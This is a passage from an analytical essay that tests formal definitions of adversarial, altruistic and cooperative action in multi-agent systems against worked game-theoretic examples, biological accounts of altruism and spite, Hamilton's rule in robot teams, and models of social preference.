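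The definition measures waste and ignores fairness, so defecting against a defector is worse than exploiting a cooperator. When A exploits a cooperator, A gains 2 of the 3 units that B loses, so most of the harm is a transfer. When both defect, A's choice makes B lose 4 units. A gains only 1 of them, and neither program gets the other 3. Most people would probably rank the two acts the other way round, because a program that sends at full rate while the other backs off is taking advantage of it, whereas one that sends because the other is already sending is protecting itself.

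The classification is even stranger when a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5. Exploiting a cooperator then raises the total payoff from 6 to 7, so it is a cooperative action as well as a self-interested one, even though B still drops from 3 to 0. Defecting against a defector now lowers the total payoff by 5, while the player who does it gains 1.

Punishment can also put an act over the threshold. Suppose A exploits B in the original game, and the network's other users later refuse A favours worth 1.5, at no loss to themselves. A's gain falls from 2 to 0.5, and the group's loss rises from 1 to 2.5 because A's later loss also counts towards welfare. The loss therefore goes from half the gain to five times the gain. A's act looks more adversarial because other agents punish A for it, even though A treated B the same way.

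A further difficulty arises when an agent can adjust how hard it competes. Skaperdas and Vaidya use a simple formula for contests, in which A's chance of winning is its spending divided by the total spending of both parties. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and neither party cares about the other. In equilibrium each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 25 and half the prize has gone on the struggle. Whether A's spending is adversarial depends on the alternative:

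| A's alternative to spending 25 | What A gains by spending 25 | What the group loses |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Spend 16 | about 2 | 9 |
| Spend 24 | about 0.02 | 1 |

A's gain equals the group's loss when the alternative is spending nothing, but the loss is about 49 times the gain when the alternative is spending 24. This is because A has already chosen its best level of spending, and a small cut from that level barely lowers its utility. The definition requires only that some alternative pass the test, so an accuser may pick whichever one makes A look worst. If effort is finely adjustable, comparing loss with gain will therefore classify almost any self-interested agent whose effort harms the group as adversarial. Only the condition that the fall in welfare must itself be large can prevent this, and that condition needs its own threshold.

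Rehák and colleagues could hardly have set the same thresholds for every system, because a loss of 3 units may be trivial in one network and ruinous in another. The designer of each system has to supply the thresholds, so two designers can apply the same definition to the same act and reach opposite conclusions. In *Towards formal model of adversarial action in multi-agent systems*, Pěchouček, Tožička and Rehák (2006) call detecting and preventing adversarial action "severely domain dependent" and acknowledge that their model has important drawbacks.

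### Whether an adversarial outcome can be Pareto optimal

Rehák and colleagues also assert that the outcome of an adversarial action is never Pareto optimal. This would be a useful result, because it would mean that whenever an agent behaves adversarially, some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off, so nobody would have good reason to defend the actual outcome.

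With three agents, an adversarial action can lead to a Pareto optimal outcome. Suppose A drives a delivery van for B and C, and gets 1 on either of the only two routes available. On the first route B gets 10 and C gets 0, and on the second B gets 0 and C gets 3. If A takes the second route, welfare is 4 instead of 11 and A gains nothing, so the choice is adversarial. But the outcome is Pareto optimal, because switching to the first route would make C worse off.

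The assertion does hold if agents can pay one another, a condition known as transferable utility. On the first route, B could pay 4 to C and 1 to A, leaving A, B and C with 2, 5 and 4, which is better for each of them than the second route. In general, if an alternative has a higher total, the agents can use it to give everyone what they get now and share out the rest.

The result also holds without payments when there are only two agents and the actor's own payoff is unchanged. The other agent must then have borne all of the lost welfare, so the alternative would have made it better off without hurting the actor. The result can fail if the actor gains even slightly. If A chooses payoffs of (2, 0) over (1, 10), it gains 1 and lowers total welfare by 9, but the outcome is Pareto optimal because A would lose by changing it. The result can also fail if the actor loses. If an agent gives up 5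 so that another gains 1, welfare falls by 4, but undoing the action would make the other agent worse off. The definition classes this inefficient generosity as irrationally adversarial.

Rehák and colleagues qualify the general statement in the 2005 paper. Their claim about rationally adversarial actions relies on the agents' ability to negotiate and transfer payoff. If payoff is not transferable, they say, even an act that causes an overall loss may count as non-adversarial, because there may be no real alternative. The van example still counts against the general statement, because A could have taken the other route without losing any payoff. For irrationally adversarial actions, they argue that both the actor and society lose. But society can lose in total while one of its members gains. If A had received 0 on the second route instead of 1, its choice would have been irrational and C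 would still have been better off.

In the final report, Pěchouček further restricts the claim to situations where agents can negotiate and transfer payoff "and" the action is irrationally adversarial. If both conditions must hold, the claim is true, but the second condition is unnecessary because transfers are enough. If either condition is sufficient, the version of the van example in which A gets 0 is a counterexample.

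According to the report, the property is most useful when there is a coalition of agents that trust one another and one outsider under suspicion. The claim has better support in that setting. If B and C pool their payoffs, they lose a total of 7 when A takes the second route, and C no longer has a separate gain. The coalition then acts as a single agent, which reduces the case to two agents, and the claim holds as long as A gains nothing.

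The agents may still fail to reach the better outcome when payments are possible, although Rehák and colleagues write as if the others could always pay an adversarial agent to cooperate. Jackson and Wilkie found that being able to promise payments can make matters worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

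| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best outcome for the group is for player 1 to swerve and player 2 to go straight, which gives a total of 3. But suppose player 1 first makes a binding promise to pay 20 to player 2 if that outcome occurs. Swerving while player 2 goes straight would then leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than the crash. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 never has to pay and gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

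Geffner and colleagues prove that a slower procedure avoids the problem. Players promise only small, capped amounts in each round, and continue only while everyone agrees. For nearly every game, some equilibrium of this procedure reaches the highest possible welfare, provided that the players can divide that welfare so that each does better than in the original equilibrium. The proof shows only that such an equilibrium exists, so the players may still settle on a worse outcome or disagree about how to divide the benefit.

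States face similar difficulties. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) argues that a state's best bargaining strategy may involve a calculated risk of war even when states can write and enforce any contract. Fearon is more hopeful about prizes that seem indivisible, since states can often add money to the bargain. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The result about Pareto optimality still holds because it requires only that a better outcome be available, but it does not show that the agents could have been expected to reach that outcome.

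In the van example, a single figure for the group does not show that A's choice hurts B and helps C. It is odd to call that choice adversarial without saying towards whom. *Utility-based Model for Classifying Adversarial Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lisý, Jakob and colleagues, 2008) classifies an agent's behaviour with respect to other agents in the system as self-interested, altruistic, competitive, cooperative or adversarial. The paper, by two members of the original group and new colleagues, also replaces the one-round game with stochastic games, in which agents act repeatedly and their actions change the situation they face next.

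### Losses that no single agent causes

Rehák and colleagues also claim that a fall in a community's social welfare implies that someone has behaved adversarially, but that adversarial behaviour does not imply a fall. The second claim is right, since other agents can make up for the damage. If one user's backup lowers the others' utility by 7 and a second user frees capacity worth 8, welfare rises although the backup may have been adversarial.

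Their argument for the first claim considers only cooperative, competitive and adversarial actions. They say that no combination of cooperative and competitive actions can lower welfare, so any loss must involve at least one adversarial action. This leaves out self-interested actions that are not adversarial. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that exploits a cooperator lowers welfare from 6 to 5, but its behaviour is not adversarial under any threshold above one half.

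Pěchouček withdraws the claim in the final report. He writes that a fall in welfare does not imply adversarial behaviour, but that an "unnecessary" fall does, whether or not the behaviour was intentional. He does not define "unnecessary", and he repeats the original argument unchanged.

The new claim is also false on the natural reading, in which a fall in welfare is unnecessary if the agents could have avoided it. Suppose two firms have servers that exchange data, and each can keep its old software or install a new version that works less well and is incompatible with the old one. Welfare, which the firms always share equally, is 5 if both keep the old version, 3 if both upgrade and 0 if only one does. Each firm hears that the other is about to upgrade, and both upgrade on the same night.

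| | Firm B waits | Firm B acts (upgrades) |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 2.5, 2.5 (total 5) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
| **Firm A acts (upgrades)** | 0, 0 (total 0) | 1.5, 1.5 (total 3) |

Welfare has fallen from 5 to 3. The firms could have avoided the loss if both had kept the old version, but neither could have avoided it alone. If B upgrades and A does not, the servers stop exchanging data and both firms get nothing. Given B's upgrade, A's upgrade therefore produces the highest welfare A could have achieved, which makes it a cooperative action. It also gives A its highest payoff. The same is true of B, so neither firm has acted adversarially, intentionally or not.

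The example contradicts the step the original argument rests on, because two cooperative actions together lower welfare. Both upgrades are cooperative, and both are also competitive under Pěchouček's baseline, since welfare would have been 0 if either firm had done nothing while the other upgraded. The argument does not account for this because each definition holds everyone else's actions fixed, whereas here both actions changed at once. The final report itself specifies that all agents choose at the same moment.

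If the agents move one at a time, a loss is easier to trace to someone. Suppose A upgrades first, while B still has the old version. Welfare drops from 5 to 0 and A loses 2.5. A could have waited, so its upgrade is irrationally adversarial. B's upgrade then raises welfare to 3. In any such sequence, if total welfare falls, at least one agent lowered it by its own move. That agent was adversarial if it gained little, but may only have been self-interested if it gained a lot.

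The claim is true if a fall counts as unnecessary only when one agent, acting alone, could have prevented a large part of it at little loss to itself. But that is the definition of an adversarial action, so the claim would add nothing. Rehák and colleagues do observe that agents may disagree about the cause of a common loss, and that a lack of norms or conventions can lead to unintentionally adversarial acts. With the two firms, no individual act is at fault. They could have prevented the loss by agreeing to upgrade only after both had tested the new version, but neither firm could have made that agreement alone.

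## Altruistic action, and how it differs from cooperation and spite

An altruistic action lowers the actor's payoff and raises the payoff of others, compared with something else the actor could have done. For example, if a faulty sensor makes program A reduce its sending rate while program B sends at full rate, A's action is altruistic in this sense, even though nobody built A to help B. Altruism as a preference is a different idea. Evolutionary biologists also define altruism by its effects, because they need a word that applies to ants and bacteria as well as to people.

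### The biologists' table

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies a social behaviour by its effects on the organism that performs it and the organism that receives it.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The biologist W. D. Hamilton used "selfishness" and "altruism" for two of these categories in 1964, and added "spite" in 1970. West and colleagues suggested "mutual benefit" for the remaining one because "cooperation" and "mutualism" already had other uses. They measure gains and losses in surviving offspring over a lifetime, but the table works equally well with payoffs. They count an act as altruistic only if the actor loses by it, whereas Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, also includes help that involves no loss.

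The actor's loss is measured against what it would have had if it had acted differently. Suppose one organism invests 2 in something that yields 6, which it shares equally with a partner that invested nothing. The investor gets back 3, for a net gain of 1, while its partner gains 3. Some biologists call the investment "weakly altruistic" because the investor gains less than its partner. West and colleagues classify it as mutual benefit because the investor would have been worse off without it.

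To use the table, an observer also has to know which organism acted. Halperin and Levy point out in *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?* that in both altruism and predation, one side gains and the other loses. A deer that slips into a pit and is eaten by a wolf benefits the wolf, but nobody would call the deer altruistic. The case is harder when a katydid (a kind of cricket) is infected by a hairworm, which needs water to reproduce, and the katydid jumps into a pond and drowns. This is altruism if the katydid acted and selfishness if the worm did, and Halperin and Levy doubt that biologists have a sound way to decide. They have similar doubts about sterile worker ants, a standard example of altruism, because the workers' sterility could instead be selfishness by the queen.

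A normal-form game removes part of this difficulty because it specifies each agent's actions in advance, and slipping into a pit is not one of the deer's actions. But cases like the hairworm's can also arise in software. If an attacker takes control of program A and makes it give up its share of the link to B, whoever models this as a game has to decide whether A or the attacker made the choice.

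### Sacrifices that waste value

In the 2005 classification by Rehák and colleagues, a "pure altruist" gives up payoff and raises social welfare, a total that includes the actor's own loss. The biologists' table depends instead on whether the recipient gains. If the actor's payoff changes by x and the others' by y, the biologists' categories depend on the signs of x and y, and the 2005 categories depend on x and x + y.

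The two can disagree. In the following examples, the actor's only alternative was to do nothing, and a change of 5 counts as large.

| Actor's payoff | Others' payoff | Welfare | Biologists' table | 2005 classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +10 | +5 | Altruism | Pure altruist |
| −10 | +5 | −5 | Altruism | Irrationally adversarial |
| −5 | −5 | −10 | Spite | Irrationally adversarial |
| +10 | −5 | +5 | Selfishness | Competitive |
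| +5 | −10 | −5 | Selfishness | Self-interested |

Suppose A gives up time on the link in which it could have sent data worth 10, so that B, which has a slower connection, can send data worth 5. Biologists would call this altruism, because B gains and A loses. It also meets both conditions of the 2005 definition of adversarial action, since A had an alternative that was 5 better for the group and 10 better for itself. The definition therefore puts A's action in the same category as spite. Pěchouček's later test, which compares the group's loss with the actor's gain, gives the same result, because A's gain is negative, so any loss to the group exceeds it.

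Even cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma can be such a sacrifice. In the version where a lone defector gets 7, a program that cooperates when the other program does gives up 4, and the other gains only 3.

One way to fix the definition is to require that an adversarial action also greatly reduce the combined payoff of the other agents. A's gift to B is then no longer adversarial, but the spiteful act in the table still is. The change hardly affects rationally adversarial actions, because when the actor's payoff stays about the same, the others must bear almost all of the group's loss. The new requirement also excludes agents that damage only themselves. Under the original definition, a program that deletes its owner's files, worth 10, is irrationally adversarial even if no one else is affected. The operator may still want to know about such a program because it needs fixing.

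When there are several recipients, "harming others" can mean lowering their total or hurting any one of them. If A gives up 10, B gains 8 and C loses 3, the others gain 5 in total, but C has reason to complain. It is clearer to say that A was altruistic towards B and harmed C. This matches how Lisý, Jakob and colleagues classify behaviour with respect to particular agents.

The alternative is to narrow the meaning of altruism. *Defining Altruism*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, reviews 30 definitions from scholarly books on human altruism. Twelve required the altruist to lose or risk something, nine did not, three required only that the altruist not benefit, and six took no clear position. Fourteen required the recipient actually to benefit, whereas twelve required only the intention. The dissertation itself defines altruism as an intentional decision to act on what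 is best from a social perspective instead of a personal one. Under this definition, giving up 10 so that someone else gains 5 would usually not be altruistic, but an act in which the actor loses nothing could be. Altruism would therefore mean much the same as deliberately choosing a cooperative action.

Changing the definition of adversarial action seems the better fix for open systems. It lets the operator keep a separate term for generosity that goes wrong, which probably calls for a different response from an attack.

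Biologists face a related problem with totals. In a population that cannot grow, each additional survivor takes a place that another would have had, so the total effect of any behaviour is zero, as in a constant-sum game. *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* (Krupp, 2013) shows that all four categories disappear if biologists add up these effects. If they separate the actor from everyone else, they can tell whether it made a sacrifice, but not whether it helped or harmed others, because any such act does some of both. Krupp proposes counting the effects on the actor and the immediate recipients, and leaving out the later effects of increased or reduced competition. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that gather iron for its neighbours, and also toxins that kill them. If making each one lowers the bacterium's own fitness, the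 first is altruistic and the second spiteful, although each eventually helps some bacteria and harms others.

### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection might seem certain to remove any trait that makes its bearers leave fewer offspring. Hamilton's explanation for altruism was that relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread through their offspring. Selection favours the help when

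r · B > C,

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness who feeds her sister's starving cub. The cub survives, so B is 1 offspring. The lioness's own healthy cub gets less food, which lowers its chance of survival, so C might be a quarter of an offspring. Since r is one half for sisters, r · B is a half, and selection favours feeding the cub.

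Selection would favour giving up 10 so that another gains 5 only if genetic relatedness, r, were greater than 2, but r is never more than 1. The recipient must therefore gain more than the actor gives up, and selection tends to eliminate wasteful sacrifice between relatives. West and colleagues designed their table for behaviours that selection has favoured, so they had little need to cover wasteful sacrifice. A program, however, can keep making such sacrifices for as long as its owner runs it.

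Spite can also satisfy Hamilton's rule, because biologists measure relatedness against an average. Krupp gives the formula R = (s − m)/(1 − m), where s measures how much ancestry the actor shares with the recipient and m is the actor's average s across the whole neighbourhood. If s is 0.1 and m is 0.4, R is −0.5. If an act lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and the recipient's by 4, B is −4 and R · B is 2, which exceeds the cost of 1. The harm leaves more room for neighbours that are more closely related to the actor.

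When r is 1, the rule becomes B > C. If the act affects nobody else, B − C is the change in summed social welfare, so the rule holds exactly when the act raises it. This is also true for several recipients if B is their combined gain. When r is one half, the recipients must gain more than twice what the actor loses.

### Robots that follow Hamilton's rule

Engineers have used the rule to decide when robots should make sacrifices for one another. Butler and Egerstedt replace genetic relatedness with relative importance, r = w_j/w_i, where w_i is the importance of the actor's task and w_j that of the recipient's. Multiplying both sides of the rule by w_i gives

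w_j · B_j − w_i · C_i > 0,

so an act passes if it raises the weighted sum of the two payoffs. This r can be greater than 1. A robot should therefore give up 10 so that another gains 5 if the other's task is more than twice as important, and a sacrifice that looks wasteful in the plain sum can be worthwhile in the weighted one.

Used this way, the rule doesn't require the actor to sacrifice anything. With equal weights, an act that raises the actor's utility by 10 and lowers another robot's by 5 has a cost of −10 and a benefit of −5, so it satisfies the rule because −5 is greater than −10. Altruistic, selfish and mutually beneficial acts can all satisfy the rule, but spiteful acts never do.

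Butler and Egerstedt's simulated robots each head for their own destination and move apart when they come close. Each robot adjusts its planned movement so that the progress it loses does not exceed the weighted gain in its neighbours' progress. Two robots trying to swap places would normally block each other, but this rule let them pass. When one was less important, it backed away first, then took the longer detour. In a simulation with eight robots, one had an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1, and all the others changed course to avoid hindering the most important one.

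Butler and Egerstedt prove that if all the robots follow the rule, and any effect between two robots is mutual, then progress towards some goals offsets any movement away from others, with each goal weighted by its importance. But the rule accounts only for the immediate effect of a movement, and they leave planning ahead to future work.

In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2025), teams give robots to other teams. The robots are identical, and each additional one improves a team's performance by no more than the previous one did. A team hands over a robot when the weighted benefit to the other team exceeds its own loss, and it chooses the transfer with the largest net gain. Karam and colleagues prove that two teams never both have reason to give each other a robot. They also conclude that the transfers end with the allocation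 that has the highest weighted sum of team performance.

The second result needs a condition they do not list, that any two teams can exchange robots directly. Suppose three equally important teams stand in a row and can trade only with their neighbours. The first team would lose 2 by giving up a robot, and the middle team would gain only 1 by receiving it. The middle team would lose 4 by giving up a robot, and the third would gain only 3. Neither transfer happens, although moving a robot from the first team to the third would raise the total by 1.

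The guarantee also fails when robots have different abilities. The rule tests one robot at a time, so it may reject the transfer of a robot with a pump and the transfer of one with a hose, even if another team badly needs both. Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* that finding the best allocation in this setting is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. They instead trained a neural network to imitate the best single round of transfers, allowing only transfers that satisfy Hamilton's rule. In five pairs of trials with 15 physical robots fighting a simulated fire, teams reassigned by the network brought the fire under control all five times, and teams with fixed membership did so twice. The comparison supports moving robots between teams, but it doesn't show that Hamilton's rule is better than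 other rules for choosing which robots to move.

*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to decide which robots should take risks. Four robots explore an area with two known hazards. Each robot's payoff rises with the information it collects, and falls with the danger it meets and the overlap between its path and the others'. A robot changes its planned path if its own loss is less than the sum of its teammates' weighted gains. In one configuration, two robots had a value of 40 and two had 15. A 15-value robot gave a 40-value robot's payoff a weight of about 2.7, so it would have accepted a loss of 10 to raise the other's payoff by 5. A 40-value robot gave a 15-value robot's payoff a weight of about 0.4.

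Butler and colleagues prove that every change a robot makes under this rule raises the weighted sum of all the robots' payoffs. Like the two firms that both upgraded their servers, the robots may still settle on a poor set of paths that no robot can improve alone. To rule this out, Butler and colleagues have to assume that the weighted sum is strictly concave and so has a single peak.

The simulations included 50 runs for each of five combinations of robot values and risk tolerances. Altruistic robots learned roughly as much about the area as selfish ones and generally stayed further apart. In teams with high or mixed values, altruistic robots also reduced the risk weighted by each robot's value, because the less valuable robots did more of the dangerous exploring. All the runs used the same map and starting positions, with only small random changes to the initial plans, so the results may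 not hold for other layouts.

### Cooperation and reciprocity

A cooperative action is the one that is best for the group, and the actor may give up nothing by taking it. A driver who keeps left because everyone else does is cooperating and also avoids a crash. In the file-backup example, running the backup at night instead of at midday is both cooperative and altruistic, because A gives up 2, the others gain 12, and no other action gives a higher total. Running it in the evening instead of at midday is altruistic, because A gives up 1 and the others gain 8, but it is not cooperative, because the night backup would have been better for the group.

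Biologists use "cooperation" differently. For West and colleagues, it is behaviour that benefits another organism and that selection has favoured at least partly because of that benefit. It therefore includes all altruism and some mutual benefit. Elephant dung helps dung beetles, but producing it is not cooperation, because elephants would do so anyway. Likewise, two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste benefit each other without cooperating. They would start to cooperate if one evolved to produce more waste because feeding the other brought it more food in return. The 2005 definition does not require that the benefit help explain the behaviour, so a program that maximises welfare by accident is still cooperative.

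Reciprocity is help that the actor expects the recipient to return. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers called it "reciprocal altruism" and used it to explain cooperation between unrelated animals. West and colleagues object that it isn't altruism, because the helper gains over its lifetime. Suppose A and B would otherwise both send at full rate in two successive rounds, getting a total of 2 each. If A backs off in the first round and B returns the favour in the second, each gets a total of 5. A's choice looks altruistic after one round, since A has lost 1 and B has gained 4, but over both rounds it is mutual benefit. If B never returns the favour, A's choice has the same effects as altruism, even though A expected a return.

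Later effects also determine how to classify punishment. Suppose A gives up 1 unit of utility to block B's traffic for a while, and B loses 3. If nothing else follows, this is spite. If B then leaves more of the link free and A gains 5 as a result, the punishment was selfish. If the extra capacity goes to other users instead, A has been altruistic towards them at B's expense. West and colleagues therefore advise against calling punishment "altruistic" before analysing who gains from it.

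## Altruism and hostility as weights on other agents' payoffs

When A gives up some of its own capacity to block B's traffic, the effects alone don't show whether A wanted to free the link for other users or simply wanted B to lose. A definition by preference starts from what A's choices maximise. In the simplest version, agent i takes the action with the highest value of

V_i = u_i + α · Σ u_j,

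where u_i is the agent's own payoff and the sum runs over the payoffs of all the other agents. V_i is the agent's effective utility, and α is its altruism weight. An agent is altruistic if α is positive, self-interested if α is zero and hostile if α is negative. With a weight of 0.5, an agent will pay anything up to 1 to bring the others 2. With a weight of −0.5, it will pay the same amount to cost them 2.

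Hogg and Jennings' formula for firebosses is the same apart from its scale. Dividing it by w_self gives α = w_soc/w_self, so a balanced fireboss has α = 1, and the attitudes on either side have α = 1/3 and α = 3. A selfless fireboss ignores its own payoff (w_self = 0), so it has no finite α.

Some game theorists put the weight on the group's total instead. Rothe (2021), in *Thou Shalt Love Thy Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest*, describes work by Hoefer and Skopalik on congestion games, in which players choose routes and delays grow as more players share them. Each player minimises a mixture of its own delay and everyone's total delay. In terms of payoffs, the mixture is (1 − α) · u_i + α · W. Since social welfare W includes the agent's own payoff,

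(1 − α) · u_i + α · W = (1 − α) · u_i + α · u_i + α · Σ u_j = u_i + α · Σ u_j,

which is the original formula. The version with W makes it easier to see that an agent with a weight of 1 maximises social welfare, and so always takes the cooperative action. Hoefer and Skopalik call such a player purely altruistic, although it counts its own payoff as much as anyone else's. If nothing the agent does can change W, any weight below 1 leads to the same choice as pure self-interest, because only the agent's own payoff is left to maximise.

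The file-backup example shows how the weight affects behaviour. If A knows the payoffs, its choice depends on α as follows.

| A's altruism weight | A's choice | A's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | Backup at night | 4 | 16 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Backup in the evening | 5 | 12 |
| −0.75 to 0.125 | Backup at midday | 6 | 4 |
| Below −0.75 | Two backups at midday | 3 | 0 |

A user who runs the single midday backup, the hard case for the 2005 definition, could be slightly altruistic, selfish or fairly hostile. Running two backups at midday, however, reveals hostility, since A gives up 3 to take another 4 from the others. A single choice narrows the weight only to a range, which makes it harder to estimate from data.

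### From Edgeworth's coefficient to social value orientation

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that two people striking a bargain might each, in their calmer moments, maximise their own utility plus some fraction of the other's. He called this weight a coefficient of effective sympathy, and thought it already applied to agreements within families. Edgeworth was interested in bargains that competition does not settle, such as those between an employer and a union, where many different agreements are Pareto optimal. Sympathy narrows the range of these agreements. Suppose one agreement gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 1, and another gives them 9 and 4. A selfish A prefers the first, but an A with a weight of 0.5 prefers the second (11 against 10.5), as B does, so the first is no longer Pareto optimal. As both coefficients approach 1, the range shrinks to the agreement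 with the highest total utility.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used the weight to explain how people play games for money. He called players altruistic if the weight is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. He kept it between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about an opponent than about themselves. He also warned that the weight depends on the units. If B's payoff is converted from dollars to cents while A's stays in dollars, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.005.

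A fixed weight did not fit the data from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts the rest or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Anyone who refuses $3 gives up $3 to cost the other player $7, which requires a weight of −3/7 or lower on the other player's payoff. Refusals were common enough that, in Levine's model, the middle group of players had to be indifferent between accepting and refusing $3, so their weight had to be −3/7. Other players accepted demands of $6 about 80% of the time and demands of around $7 about 65% of the time. For someone with a weight of −3/7, demanding $7 is therefore worth 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3), or 3.71, and demanding $6 is worth only 3.43. Yet members of the middle group demanded $6, which implies less hostility than their refusals did.

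Levine's solution was to let each player's weight depend on the opponent's character. Player i's weight on player j's payoff becomes

(a_i + λ · a_j)/(1 + λ),

where a_i and a_j are the two players' basic dispositions and λ measures how much the opponent's matters. With λ at 0.45, Levine could fit the results with 28% of players at 0.29, 52% at −0.22 and 20% at −0.9. A player from the middle group then has a weight of about −0.43 towards an opponent known to be spiteful, but only −0.06 towards a known altruist. Even the altruists have a slightly negative weight, −0.08, towards a spiteful opponent. Hostility towards one opponent may therefore be a response to that opponent.

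On these figures, 72% of people have a hostile disposition, and someone in the middle group would pay about 22 cents to cost a random stranger a dollar. That seems too grim, because a refusal in the model can only come from a wish to reduce the other player's payoff, so the figures may count anger at a greedy demand as a general dislike of strangers. Levine found that the same dispositions would make no difference in an auction where nine buyers bid for an item worth $10 to each of them. If the seller always sells, the total gain is $10 whoever wins, so spiteful and altruistic buyers have the same reasons to bid as selfish ones.

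Psychologists measure a similar preference, called social value orientation, as an angle. A person with angle θ maximises cos θ times their own payoff plus sin θ times the other person's, so for angles between −90° and 90° the altruism weight is tan θ. *Modelling agent's preferences by its designer's social value orientation* (Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau, 2018) gives the usual boundaries between categories of orientation, which convert to weights as follows.

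| Orientation | Angle | Altruism weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67.5° to 112.5° | Above 2.41, up to 90° |
| Cooperative | 22.5° to 67.5° | 0.41 to 2.41 |
| Individualistic | −22.5° to 22.5° | −0.41 to 0.41 |
| Competitive | −67.5° to −22.5° | −2.41 to −0.41 |

Unlike α, the angle can also describe people who give their own payoff no weight (90°) or a negative weight (beyond 90°). In one common test, the ring measure, a person makes 24 choices between two ways of dividing points with a stranger. For example, one option gives the chooser 26 and the stranger 97, and the other gives the chooser 38 and the stranger 92. Choosing the first means giving up 12 points so that the stranger gains 5, which requires a weight above 2.4 on the stranger's payoff, almost exactly the boundary between "cooperative" and "altruistic". The tester adds up the points each party received over all the choices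 and calculates the angle from the two totals.

Social value orientation labels do not match Levine's. His altruists, at 0.29, and his mildly spiteful middle group, at −0.22, would both count as individualists on the ring measure. Together they make up 80% of his population, whereas social value orientation tests typically classify 24% of people as individualistic, about half as cooperative and 13% as competitive. The difference may come partly from the fact that the stranger in the ring measure has done nothing to provoke the participant, whereas a player in Levine's data may have just demanded $7 out of $10.

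Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau also describe a player at 45° as fair, but a player who weights both payoffs equally would prefer a division of 9 and 0 to one of 4 and 4. They were mainly interested in software, and asked students to write programs that played a long series of randomly generated games. They found a medium to high correlation between the programs' orientations and the students'. A program's altruism weight may therefore reflect its designer's attitude even if the designer never chose a value for it.

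### Rules that a single weight cannot express

An agent can take account of others without adding up weighted payoffs. *Cooperative and Non-cooperative, Integrative and Distributive Market Games* (Laskowski, 2008) lists several rules for doing this in a study of telephone companies, which compete for customers but have to connect their networks. Suppose company B can choose any of six contracts for connecting with company A.

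| Contract | B's payoff | A's payoff | Rule that leads B to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | Maximise B's payoff, and break ties in A's favour |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | Maximise B's payoff, and break ties against A |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | Maximise B's payoff, provided A gets at least 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | Maximise the total |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | Maximise A's payoff |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | Minimise A's payoff |

Laskowski calls the rule behind contract 5 the most altruistic and the rule behind contract 1 the least. Contracts 6 and 2 are their hostile counterparts.

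Most of these choices also follow from some altruism weight. B picks contract 6 for weights below −5, contract 2 between −5 and 0, contract 1 between 0 and 0.5, contract 4 between 0.5 and 4, and contract 5 above 4. But no weight leads to contract 3, because B would need a weight above 1 to prefer it to contract 1 and one below 0.25 to prefer it to contract 4. An observer who assumed that B had a fixed weight could not explain the choice of contract 3, although the rule behind it is simple. Companies often follow such a rule when they promise a minimum level of service and otherwise look after themselves. Laskowski notes that such thresholds need care because a rule may be impossible to satisfy, as a minimum of 11 for A would be here.

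Companies may also care about the gap between their payoffs. Laskowski argues that a company which falls far enough behind its rival tends to fall further behind, so maximising the gap can make sense in the long run. But if payoff includes future profits, maximising the gap may be self-interest rather than hostility.

An agent that tries to make payoffs equal is harder to label as altruistic or hostile. Suppose B can choose between 1 each and an outcome that gives A 2 and B 3. An equalising B picks 1 each, which lowers B's payoff by 2 and A's by 1, and looks like spite. If the choice is between 3 each and an outcome that gives A 2 and B 3, the same B picks 3 each, which helps A without lowering B's own payoff. Similarly, in economists' models of envy and guilt, an agent that dislikes inequality puts a negative weight on the other's payoff when it is behind and a positive one when it is ahead.

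Laskowski also argues that hostile players sometimes find it easier to agree than altruistic ones. His example doesn't quite work, because one player's rule selects a different outcome from the one he gives, but a simpler example does. Suppose A and B can agree on payoffs of (6, 5), (5, 6) or (4, 4), with A's listed first. If both are altruistic, and each maximises its own payoff provided the other gets at least 5, A wants (6, 5) and B wants (5, 6). If both are hostile, and each insists that the other get no more than 4, they both want (4, 4), which is the worst outcome for the group.

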